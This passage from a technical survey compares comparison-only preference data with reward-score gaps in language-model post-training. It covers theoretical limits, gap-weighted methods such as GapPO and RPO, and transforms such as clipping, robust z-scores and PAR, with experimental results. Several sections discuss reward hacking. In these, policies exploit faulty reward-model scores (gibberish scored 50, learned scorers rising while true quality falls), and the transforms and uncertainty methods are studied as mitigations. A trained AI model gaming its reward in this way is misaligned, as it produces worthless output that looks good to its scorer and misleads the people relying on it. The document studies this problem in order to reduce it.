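Several theoretical results show how much a learner can lose when its data contain only comparisons. They concern data from annotators, but a rank transform reduces reward scores to the same kind of information. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best model from comparisons of responses, however many it has. Their proof uses two models and two prompts, with each model giving the better response to a different prompt. Two developers can agree on both comparisons but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm must choose the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for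 one of them.

In their example with three prompts, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one, an improvement worth 100, and model B has better wording on the other two, each worth 0.2. Counting wins puts B ahead by two to one, but adding up the improvements puts A ahead by 100 to 0.4. With two responses per prompt, z-scores have the same problem as ranks, because they are always 1 and −1. Both discard the spread between the rewards, which shows how important each prompt is.

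In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show how large the loss can be. In their model, a language model learns $m$ skills in pretraining, and further training only teaches it which skill to use for each query. There are far more queries than skills, so the model has to treat many different queries alike. Even with a perfect annotator who will compare any two responses, for every pretrained model and every training algorithm there is some set of true utilities for which the best achievable average utility is at least order $\sqrt{m}$ times the algorithm's. This holds even if the utilities of the skills add up to 1 for each query.

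This is because a strategy can be nearly the best on every query and still win few comparisons. The following example takes its form from one of theirs, but the numbers are illustrative. A model can't distinguish three queries and has to choose one strategy for all of them.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
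| Utility on query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Total GOPO advantage | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total z-score | 0.24 | −1.89 | 1.65 |

Strategy C has the highest total utility but comes second on every query, so A scores higher under ranks. C scores higher under z-scores because they keep the relative gaps. Zhao and colleagues suggest that checking one's work during a long calculation is a strategy like C, since it makes the answer to an easy question slightly worse but can prevent a wrong answer to a hard one. For 50 reasoning questions, they found two correct answers each, one with backtracking and one without, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases.

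Preferences can also differ between people. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a population of users whose utilities for each response lie between 0 and 1. Each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model: the user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x)-u(y)))$. (They write $\beta$ for $\kappa$, which has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility that any policy could reach and the average utility that the method's policy does reach. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

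$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited users. The bound is 1.08 for $\kappa = 1$, 2.5 for $\kappa = 5$ and 5.0 for $\kappa = 10$.

The proof uses an example with one valuable response among many ordinary ones. With $\kappa = 5$, suppose that 2.5% of users get a utility of 1 from the special response and 0 from every other. The remaining users get 0 from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. The minority almost always chooses the special response, and the majority chooses against it only slightly more often than chance, so it wins half its comparisons, as does every other response. Its average utility is 0.025, compared with about 0.010 for each of the others, but it can't be identified from the comparisons. This happens because the sigmoid is steepest at zero, so a utility gap of 1 shifts the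 choice probability by much less than 100 times the shift from a gap of 0.01.

Random variation in choices therefore contains information about strength of preference, and this information disappears as choices become consistent. If one user compared the same responses many times, a Bradley–Terry fit would recover that user's gaps exactly. Zhao and colleagues doubt that annotators' inconsistency reliably measures strength in practice, and using it would also require knowing the exact relationship between the two. They prove a loss of order $m$ under a different choice rule, where the probability of choosing a response is proportional to its utility. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, which is too few to estimate how consistent the choice is.

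Fitting a reward model does not resolve disagreement among users. Gölz and colleagues show that the usual pipeline of fitting one reward model to everybody's choices and then training a policy on it has a distortion of at least about $\kappa$ for large $\kappa$, twice the unavoidable amount. Under a limit on KL divergence, its distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in comparisons, matches the lower bound exactly. The method with the best guarantee therefore uses only win rates. The size of a reward gap helps only if it is accurate, and here the fitted gaps describe an average that matches no real user.

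These are worst cases, and real losses can be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured utility with held-out ratings. For the worst-served group of people, the best single choice was on average 1.28 times as good as the one Nash learning found. A version that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this ratio to 1.08. Small amounts of numerical feedback can also help a great deal. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a constant using a number of numerical ratings proportional to only $(\log m)^2$.

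### Experiments that use the gaps

One way to restore the missing information is to keep each pair's hard label but give more weight to pairs with clearer differences. *GapPO* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) weights each pair in the loss by the absolute difference between its two quality scores. A pair with scores of 4.8 and 1.2 has a weight of 3.6, and a pair with scores of 3.2 and 2.9 has 0.3, so the first counts 12 times as much. The weights matter when the model can get some pairs right only by getting others wrong.

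Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and report that GapPO consistently outperformed four other methods, including SimPO. Models trained with GapPO ranked pairs more accurately, and their implied rewards correlated better with the annotation scores. Both measures assess how well a model ranks existing responses, not the quality of the responses it writes.

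The gap can also be the target itself. Whitfill and Slocum's version of DPO minimizes

$$\ell = (u - w)^2$$

where $u$ is the difference in implied rewards from the DPO loss and $w$ is the measured difference in quality. They compared it with ordinary DPO in a simulation, using an existing reward model as the ground truth. The gap-based version learned from the reward difference and DPO only from its sign. Starting from a Mistral-7B model, the gap-based version reached a mean reward about 50% higher, measured as improvement over the starting model. It did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. On pairs with small differences the two methods performed about equally, and the advantage of using gaps grew with the size of the difference.

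Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (RPO), reached a different result with a similar design. They treated Nemotron-4-340B-RM as the ground truth, using it both to supply the training signal and to judge the outcome. They started from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and used 120,000 prompts, pairing the highest-scoring of several responses to each prompt with a random one. RPO fits the policy's implied reward gap to the scorer's gap multiplied by a constant $\eta$. One version uses the soft label $q = \sigma(\eta(R_1-R_2))$. As $\eta$ grows, the label approaches 1 and the method becomes DPO, so comparing this version with DPO isolates the effect of the gap. Another version uses the squared loss above.

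The table gives win rates in percent against the starting model on test prompts from the same source as the training prompts. The online methods sample four new responses per prompt at each step. RLOO, one of these methods, subtracts the mean reward of the other responses from each response's reward and does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Method | Training signal | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
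| DPO, offline | Order only | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| RPO with soft labels, offline | Gaps | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| RPO with squared loss, offline | Gaps | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| RPO with softmax targets, online | Gaps | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| RLOO, online | Gaps | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| RPO with softmax targets, online | Gaps from a learned scorer | 57.3 | 52.9 |
| RLOO, online | Gaps from a learned scorer | 57.3 | 52.6 |

Offline, soft labels gave no advantage over hard ones. The 8B difference is within the confidence intervals, and each 70B figure comes from a single run. On AlpacaEval prompts, soft labels scored slightly higher at 8B (72.8% against 71.6%) and slightly lower at 70B. The squared loss did clearly worse than DPO at both sizes, although the same loss worked very well for Whitfill and Slocum.

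The choice of pairs may explain part of the disagreement. Pairing the best response with a random one produces few near ties, so hard labels are rarely misleading. The squared loss is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards, because it penalizes a policy for separating two responses too far as well as too little. A method that uses this loss can therefore do worse than DPO even if the gaps contain useful information. The online results do not settle the question. RPO with softmax targets beats RLOO, by seven points at 70B, but both methods use gaps. Sun and colleagues suggest that the softmax normalizes the rewards much as GRPO does, so the advantage may come from limiting large differences rather than from using them.

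Whitfill and Slocum also asked five human annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators reported that this took roughly 6% to 10% longer than choosing the better response. In a small experiment, two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments selected the preferred model 90% of the time, and training on choices did so 83% of the time. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

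With full training, the difference was smaller. The gap-based model and DPO produced the preferred response at almost the same rate, 51.6% and 51.1%. Weighted by the stated payments, the rates were 56.7% and 52.8%. The gap-based model did better where the responses differed in substance and worse where they differed in style, as expected if it concentrates on the more important improvements. On Arena-Hard, both models' win rates against GPT-4 were low and only about two points apart, at 5.9% for the gap-based model and 3.8% for DPO.

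### Whether the gaps can be trusted

All these benefits depend on the gaps being accurate. In both simulations the scorer was also the judge, so its gaps were correct by definition. When Sun and colleagues instead used a new reward model trained on the preference data, the online methods' win rate fell from about 78% to 57% at 8B, and to barely above 50% at 70B. The learned scorer's rewards kept rising while the ground-truth rewards fell. Gaps can be harmful even if the order is right, as Zhang and colleagues' experiment with stretched rewards showed.

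A reward model's gaps can be calibrated in two senses. They can predict how often annotators prefer one response to another, and expected calibration error measures how well they do so. They can also measure how much better one response is, which is what matters for the safe and risky policies. A model can predict preference rates perfectly and still be useless for measuring how much better a response is. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry gaps would be about equal, even though the medical correction matters far more.

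They tested the second sense by comparing their DPO model's implied gaps with the payments that annotators stated for pairs outside the training set. The model trained on payments had a mean squared error 56% lower than the DPO model, which was trained on choices. This supports the view that choices are a poor measure of strength of preference, but the test favours the payment model, which was trained to minimize the same error. DPO training doesn't put the gaps in units of payment, so unless the researchers rescaled them first, some of the error reflects the difference in units. A fairer test would fit one scale factor to the DPO gaps before comparing them.

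Their evidence from the distribution of stated payments is weaker. That distribution was more peaked and had thinner tails than the logistic distribution, which they take as a violation of the Bradley–Terry model. But the model assumes logistic noise when someone compares a given pair, and makes no assumption about how the true gaps vary across pairs. The payments were also hypothetical.

If the gaps between a reward model's scores mainly reflect how much annotators agreed, ranking the scores loses less than the theory might suggest. Much of the information about how important each difference was had already been lost in the comparisons used to train the model. Ranking still discards the model's confidence, which would help in near ties.

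Differences between measured rewards need no calibration against human choices. If one program passes nine of ten tests and another passes one, the 0.8 difference in pass rate is a fact about the programs. Reward-weighted methods make particular sense in combinatorial optimization, such as finding the shortest delivery route, because a formula gives the exact quality of each solution. *APO2CS* (2026) uses a pairwise loss with a factor of one plus the normalized difference in quality, so the gradient depends on the size of an improvement as well as on the model's current error.

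The share of tests a program passes can be exact and still be a poor measure of the program's value. The same bug may cause half the tests to fail for one problem and only one test to fail for another, and a program that passes 99% of its tests may be useless if the remaining test checks for data loss. The share also depends on how many tests someone wrote for each feature. Pass/fail rewards avoid the question of how gaps compare in size because a group contains only one gap, between passing and failing.

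Accurate reward gaps do not guarantee better training either. In Matrenok and colleagues' LeetCode experiment, REBEL used measured reward gaps but did worse than DPO, although coarse tuning may explain the result.

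## Transforms that keep part of the magnitude

A training signal can limit what one extreme score does and still keep some of the size of reward differences. Most transforms of this kind preserve moderate differences and flatten large ones, with a setting that determines where the flattening begins.

### Clipping and Winsorizing

Clipping replaces any score outside the limits $a$ and $b$ with the nearer limit:

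$$\mathrm{clip}(R,a,b) = \min(\max(R,a),\,b)$$

Clipping preserves the gaps between rewards within its limits and removes the gaps between rewards beyond the same limit. The limits are the tuning parameters. Fixed limits suit rewards with a known scale, but a reward model's zero point can differ between prompts, so developers often compute the limits from the data.

The group's mean and standard deviation are a poor basis for the limits, because an outlier moves both. In the earlier group of eight where the scorer gives the worst response 50 instead of 0.2, the mean is 7.2 and the standard deviation is 16.2. An upper limit one standard deviation above the mean would therefore be 23.4, although the best response scores only 1.6.

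Winsorizing replaces the $k$ highest scores with the next highest, and the $k$ lowest with the next lowest. With $k=1$, the faulty score of 50 becomes 1.6 and the 0.5 becomes 0.6. The z-score of the best response rises from −0.34 to 1.24, although the faulty response now ties with it. If the top two scores are both faulty, $k=1$ fails because it only replaces the highest with the second highest. Winsorizing can also remove correct information. If only one of eight responses passes a test, $k=1$ turns the pass into a failure, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

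### Robust standardization and mixtures with ranks

A robust version of the z-score uses the median as its centre and the median absolute deviation (MAD) as its measure of spread:

$$z^{\mathrm{rob}}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{med}(R)}{1.4826\;\mathrm{MAD}}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{med}_i\,\big|R_i - \mathrm{med}(R)\big|$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. In the group with the faulty 50, the other seven responses get robust scores from −1.25 to 0.87, whereas their ordinary z-scores differ by only 0.07. But the faulty response gets a robust score of 94 because, as Li and colleagues showed, an outlier's score has no limit when the outlier can't affect the divisor. Robust standardization therefore also needs a clip, for example at ±2 or ±3, and the clip level becomes the tuning parameter.

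Robust standardization has two other weaknesses. The MAD is zero when more than half of the group share one score, which is common with pass/fail rewards, so the code needs a minimum value for the denominator. Robust standardization also removes the group's overall spread, as the ordinary z-score does.

A mixture combines a rank score $s_i$ with the z-score $z_i$:

$$A_i = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda) z_i$$

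Both parts are bounded for a given group size, so the mixture is too. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the ranks count, and it is easiest to interpret if the rank scores have a standard deviation of 1, like the z-scores. In the earlier group with rewards of −9, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, ranks gave the tiny gap between 0.91 and 0.93 twice the weight of the large one. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the advantages are −1.54, 0.06, 0.51 and 0.96, so the large gap now counts 1.8 times as much as the tiny one. This improves on ranks, but the near tie still has far more influence than its size justifies. The mixture also doesn't restore the group's spread.

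### Sigmoids around a reference response

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transform from a definition of success. They call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference response with reward $r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$. They want the trained policy to sample from the reference policy's responses in proportion to the probability that each is good, raised to the power $1/\beta$. The closed form of the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{u/\beta}$, so the reward $u$ has to be the logarithm of that probability. Under Bradley–Terry this is

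$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(R(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Well below the reference score, $u$ falls almost one for one with the reward. Its slope is 0.5 at the reference, and above the reference $u$ levels off towards zero. The reference score is the tuning parameter. A low one makes rewards saturate early, and a very high one leaves $u$ almost linear in the reward.

Suppose one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another would beat it 99.9% of the time. With raw rewards and $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the better response against the other by 10. With $u$, it multiplies them by 1.01. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factors are about 11 billion with raw rewards and 1.09 with $u$.

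The upper bound also keeps $Z(x)$ finite, however heavy the right tail of the rewards, because $u$ never exceeds zero and so $e^{u/\beta}$ never exceeds 1. The transform has no lower bound, so a faulty score of −50 stays close to −50.

Wang and colleagues' probabilistic definition also gives a way to combine scorers. If the judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the sum of the two transformed rewards is the log-probability that the response is good in both respects. A response that beats the references 90% of the time on each property is 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects as one that beats them 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. The sum of the raw rewards is the same for both responses, because the second response's very high score on one property makes up for its poor score on the other.

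Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM-2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For helpfulness, they set the reference at an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as reference responses. They varied the strength of the KL penalty and compared win rates at equal divergence from the starting model. Models trained on the transformed reward won at every divergence, according to both judges, so a larger move away from the starting model can't explain the result. At equal divergence, they also had fewer very high and very low scores, wrote fewer lists, and told users to consult a professional less often. The reward models favoured both of these habits.

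Their ablation shows that the reference matters as much as the log-sigmoid. Subtracting $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected, because a constant for each prompt cancels in the optimal policy. Using the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt gave worse results than raw rewards.

A plain sigmoid limits the reward on both sides. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, average it over $M$ reference responses and call the method Preference as Reward (PAR):

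$$R_{\mathrm{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(R(x,y) - r^{m}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

PAR is a smoothed quantile reward. The quantile reward counts each reference response as beaten or not beaten, while PAR uses the Bradley–Terry probability of beating it. With reference scores of 0, 1 and 2, responses that score 2.1, 6 and 50 all have an estimated quantile of 1, but their PAR rewards are 0.72, 0.99 and 1.00. PAR separates a narrow win from a clear one but barely separates a clear win from an absurdly large one. If the developer multiplies the score differences by a steepness $k$ before applying the sigmoid, a large $k$ makes PAR approach the quantile reward, except at ties, and a small $k$ makes it nearly linear in the score.

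### Results with bounded rewards

Fu and colleagues compared several of these transforms by training Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. The table gives results after one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses on both benchmarks, and the AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected win rates against the starting model.

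| Reward used in training | Bounds | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw | None | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Standardized by the running mean and standard deviation | None | 0.0 | 1.51 |
| Clipped one standard deviation from the running mean | Both sides, moving | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Scaled by the running minimum and maximum | 0 to 1 | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile | Above only | 47.6 | 4.82 |
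| PAR, ten reference responses | 0 to 1 | 70.8 | 5.06 |

Training on raw rewards ruined the model, and clipping the rewards did not help. One likely reason is that the clipping limits followed the running mean, so they could rise with the policy's scores. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues capped the reward at a fixed value, and lowering that cap improved the win rate.

But much of the benefit may come from a KL penalty that is stronger relative to the reward. A sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so with the same penalty coefficient, PAR shrinks reward differences relative to the penalty by at least a factor of four. Dividing rewards by their range has a similar effect whenever the range exceeds one point. Fu and colleagues used the same coefficient, 0.005, for every transform. When they raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw rewards, the win rate also improved. Wang and colleagues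 needed a smaller penalty with the log-sigmoid to reach the same divergence as with raw rewards, and they adjusted for this, so their comparison is better evidence that the shape of the curve matters.

Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that PAR barely improves the win rate of the best checkpoint. A developer who stops training on raw rewards at the right moment gets a model that is nearly as good. PAR mainly makes the timing less critical, because the win rate stays high for longer. With Qwen3-4B-Base, training on raw rewards did not collapse, and PAR's advantage was less clear.

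They attribute part of the benefit to PPO's critic, a second network that learns to predict the policy's future reward. The critic is trained with a squared error, so very large rewards make it harder to train. They support this with a theorem that bounds the variance of the discounted rewards by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. But they set $\gamma$ to 0.999, which makes the bound a million, far too high to explain the stable training. PAR's smaller effect with GRPO, which has no critic, is better evidence. However, GRPO's z-scores already limit each advantage, which could explain the smaller effect just as well.

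### A power transform that widens the gaps

The transforms so far compress extreme differences. Cui and colleagues do the opposite. They study black-box distillation, where a small student model learns from the text of a larger teacher whose internals are hidden. A critic learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's, and its scores for eight student responses serve as rewards for GRPO. (This critic is a scorer, unlike PPO's critic.) Cui and colleagues raise the size of each z-score to a power and keep its sign:

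$$\hat r_i = \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\,|z_i|^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1.5$$

They then standardize the results again to get the advantages. The exponent $\gamma$ is the only tuning parameter. A value of 1 leaves the z-scores unchanged, and larger values emphasize responses far from the mean. In the clean group of eight, the gap between the two best responses grows from 0.44 to 0.65, and the gap between the two middle responses shrinks from 0.22 to 0.07.

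The second standardization keeps every advantage within $\sqrt{G-1}$, but the transform adds no protection against outliers. With the faulty score of 50, the range of advantages among the other seven responses shrinks further, from 0.07 to 0.04. Cui and colleagues rely on the penalty described earlier for stability, and they apply it while training the critic.

They argue against ranks because normal scores preserve the critic's order but discard its margins, which show how clearly one response beats another. The table gives their ablation results for a Qwen2.5-1.5B student. An LLM judge rates the student's answer and a reference answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the student's rating as a percentage of the sum of the two, so 50 means equal quality.

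| Transform before the final standardization | Prompts from the training source | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.40 | |
| Larger reward for the top response only | 46.44 | 46.41 |
| Empirical quantiles mapped to a fixed distribution | 46.63 | 46.74 |
| Normal scores | 46.69 | 46.35 |
| Power, $\gamma = 1.5$ | 47.36 | 47.13 |

Every transform goes through the same final standardization, so the advantages have the same average size. This removes the confounding of ranking with step length found in the GOPO experiments. The power transform does best on both measures, but normal scores also do slightly better than untransformed rewards, so the ablation does not show that discarding the margins hurts. The differences are also small. If the reference answer gets an 8, the power transform's lead of 0.67 points over normal scores means a rating of about 7.2 instead of 7.0.

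Comparing the second and third transforms in the table gives an idea of the noise. Cui and colleagues name the normal distribution as an example of the fixed distribution for the quantile mapping. If they used it, the mapping was almost the same as normal scores, yet the two differ by 0.39 points on the other test sets. The power transform leads the quantile mapping by the same amount there. Cui and colleagues repeated the judging with five random seeds, but not the training, and they are defending their own method.

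Their results for different exponents raise another doubt:

| Student | $\gamma=1.0$ | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.40 | 47.29 | 47.34 | 47.36 | 47.30 | 47.02 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.52 | 50.20 | 50.15 | 50.19 | 50.14 | 49.72 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from raising the exponent from 1.0 to 1.2, although this barely changes the signal. In the clean group of eight, the advantages at $\gamma = 1.2$ correlate with the z-scores at 0.998. If wider gaps caused the improvement, it should grow more gradually with the exponent. An unlucky training run at $\gamma = 1.0$ could explain the pattern for the 3B student, which scored lower there than the original distillation method did without either of Cui and colleagues' changes (48.44). With a second epoch of adversarial training, the benefit of adding the power transform to the calibrated critic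 shrinks from 2.67 points to 0.67 for the 3B student and from 0.96 to 0.32 for the 1.5B student, so part of the transform's effect may be faster early learning.

The ablation also can't show whether the margins carry useful information. The critic's training already pushes its scores towards normal quantiles. If the scores matched those quantiles exactly, the margins would depend only on rank, and the power transform would be another rank transform, with larger steps at the ends. For eight responses, it would raise the standardized gap between the top two from 0.70 to 1.01. Applying the same power to the normal scores would have separated the effect of these larger steps from the effect of the margins.

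Cui and colleagues also reject global transforms, which apply one fixed function to the scores of every prompt, because such a function can't adapt to a group whose scores are nearly tied. They report no evaluation scores for global transforms. Adapting to each group also widens gaps that consist mostly of noise, a drawback they don't discuss.

### True and false extremes

Two example groups each have five responses, four of which are ordinary and score 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. In the first group, the fifth response is gibberish that the scorer mistakenly gives 50. In the second, the fifth response is the only correct solution and scores 8. The table shows the fifth response's transformed score and its share of the update, defined as its share of the summed squared advantages after subtracting the group mean. The sigmoid uses a reference score of 1.0, and the rank scores have a standard deviation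 of 1.

| Transform | Score, false extreme | Score, real extreme | Share, false extreme | Share, real extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-score | 2.00 | 1.98 | 80% | 78% |
| Half rank, half z-score | 1.71 | 1.70 | 68% | 64% |
| Sigmoid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67% | 67% |
| Robust score, clipped at ±2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 53% | 53% |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 1.41 | 1.41 | 40% | 40% |

Every transform gives the gibberish at least as much weight as the correct solution. Scores alone can't distinguish the two cases, so any transform gives both roughly the same share of the update. Ranks reduce the share that goes to gibberish, but they also reduce the share that goes to the one correct solution. All five transforms still give the highest score a positive advantage, so none can make training worthwhile if most of a scorer's extreme values are false.

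Separating the two cases requires information from outside the scores, such as a test that runs the program or a second scorer with different weaknesses. Averaging several reward models can reduce the error before any transform is applied. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, training with untransformed rewards reached a win rate of 60.7% when the reward model averaged the weights of five separately trained models, compared with 0.1% for a single model. Averaging can't remove errors that all the models share, and training several models takes more compute.

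Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate the uncertainty from a single reward model. They ask how much its final layer would have to change before a response's advantage switched sign. That layer turns a vector of features $h_j$ into a score through a weight vector $w$, so with undivided advantages the smallest such change is

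$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's mean feature vector. Training multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets the degree of caution. This reduces the weight of responses whose sign is fragile, and reverses the update when $\Delta_j$ is below $\epsilon$. Since $A_j = w\cdot(h_j - \bar h)$, the length of the feature difference cancels, and $\Delta_j$ depends only on its direction relative to $w$. A huge score therefore earns no extra trust by its size. On summarization and instruction-following tasks, with a separate reward model standing in for human judgment, the method had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of an ensemble of reward models and three other baselines. It can treat gibberish and a correct solution differently if their features differ in direction. But if the scorer has learned to reward length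 itself, the features of a long, empty answer may point along $w$, and the answer would keep most of its weight.
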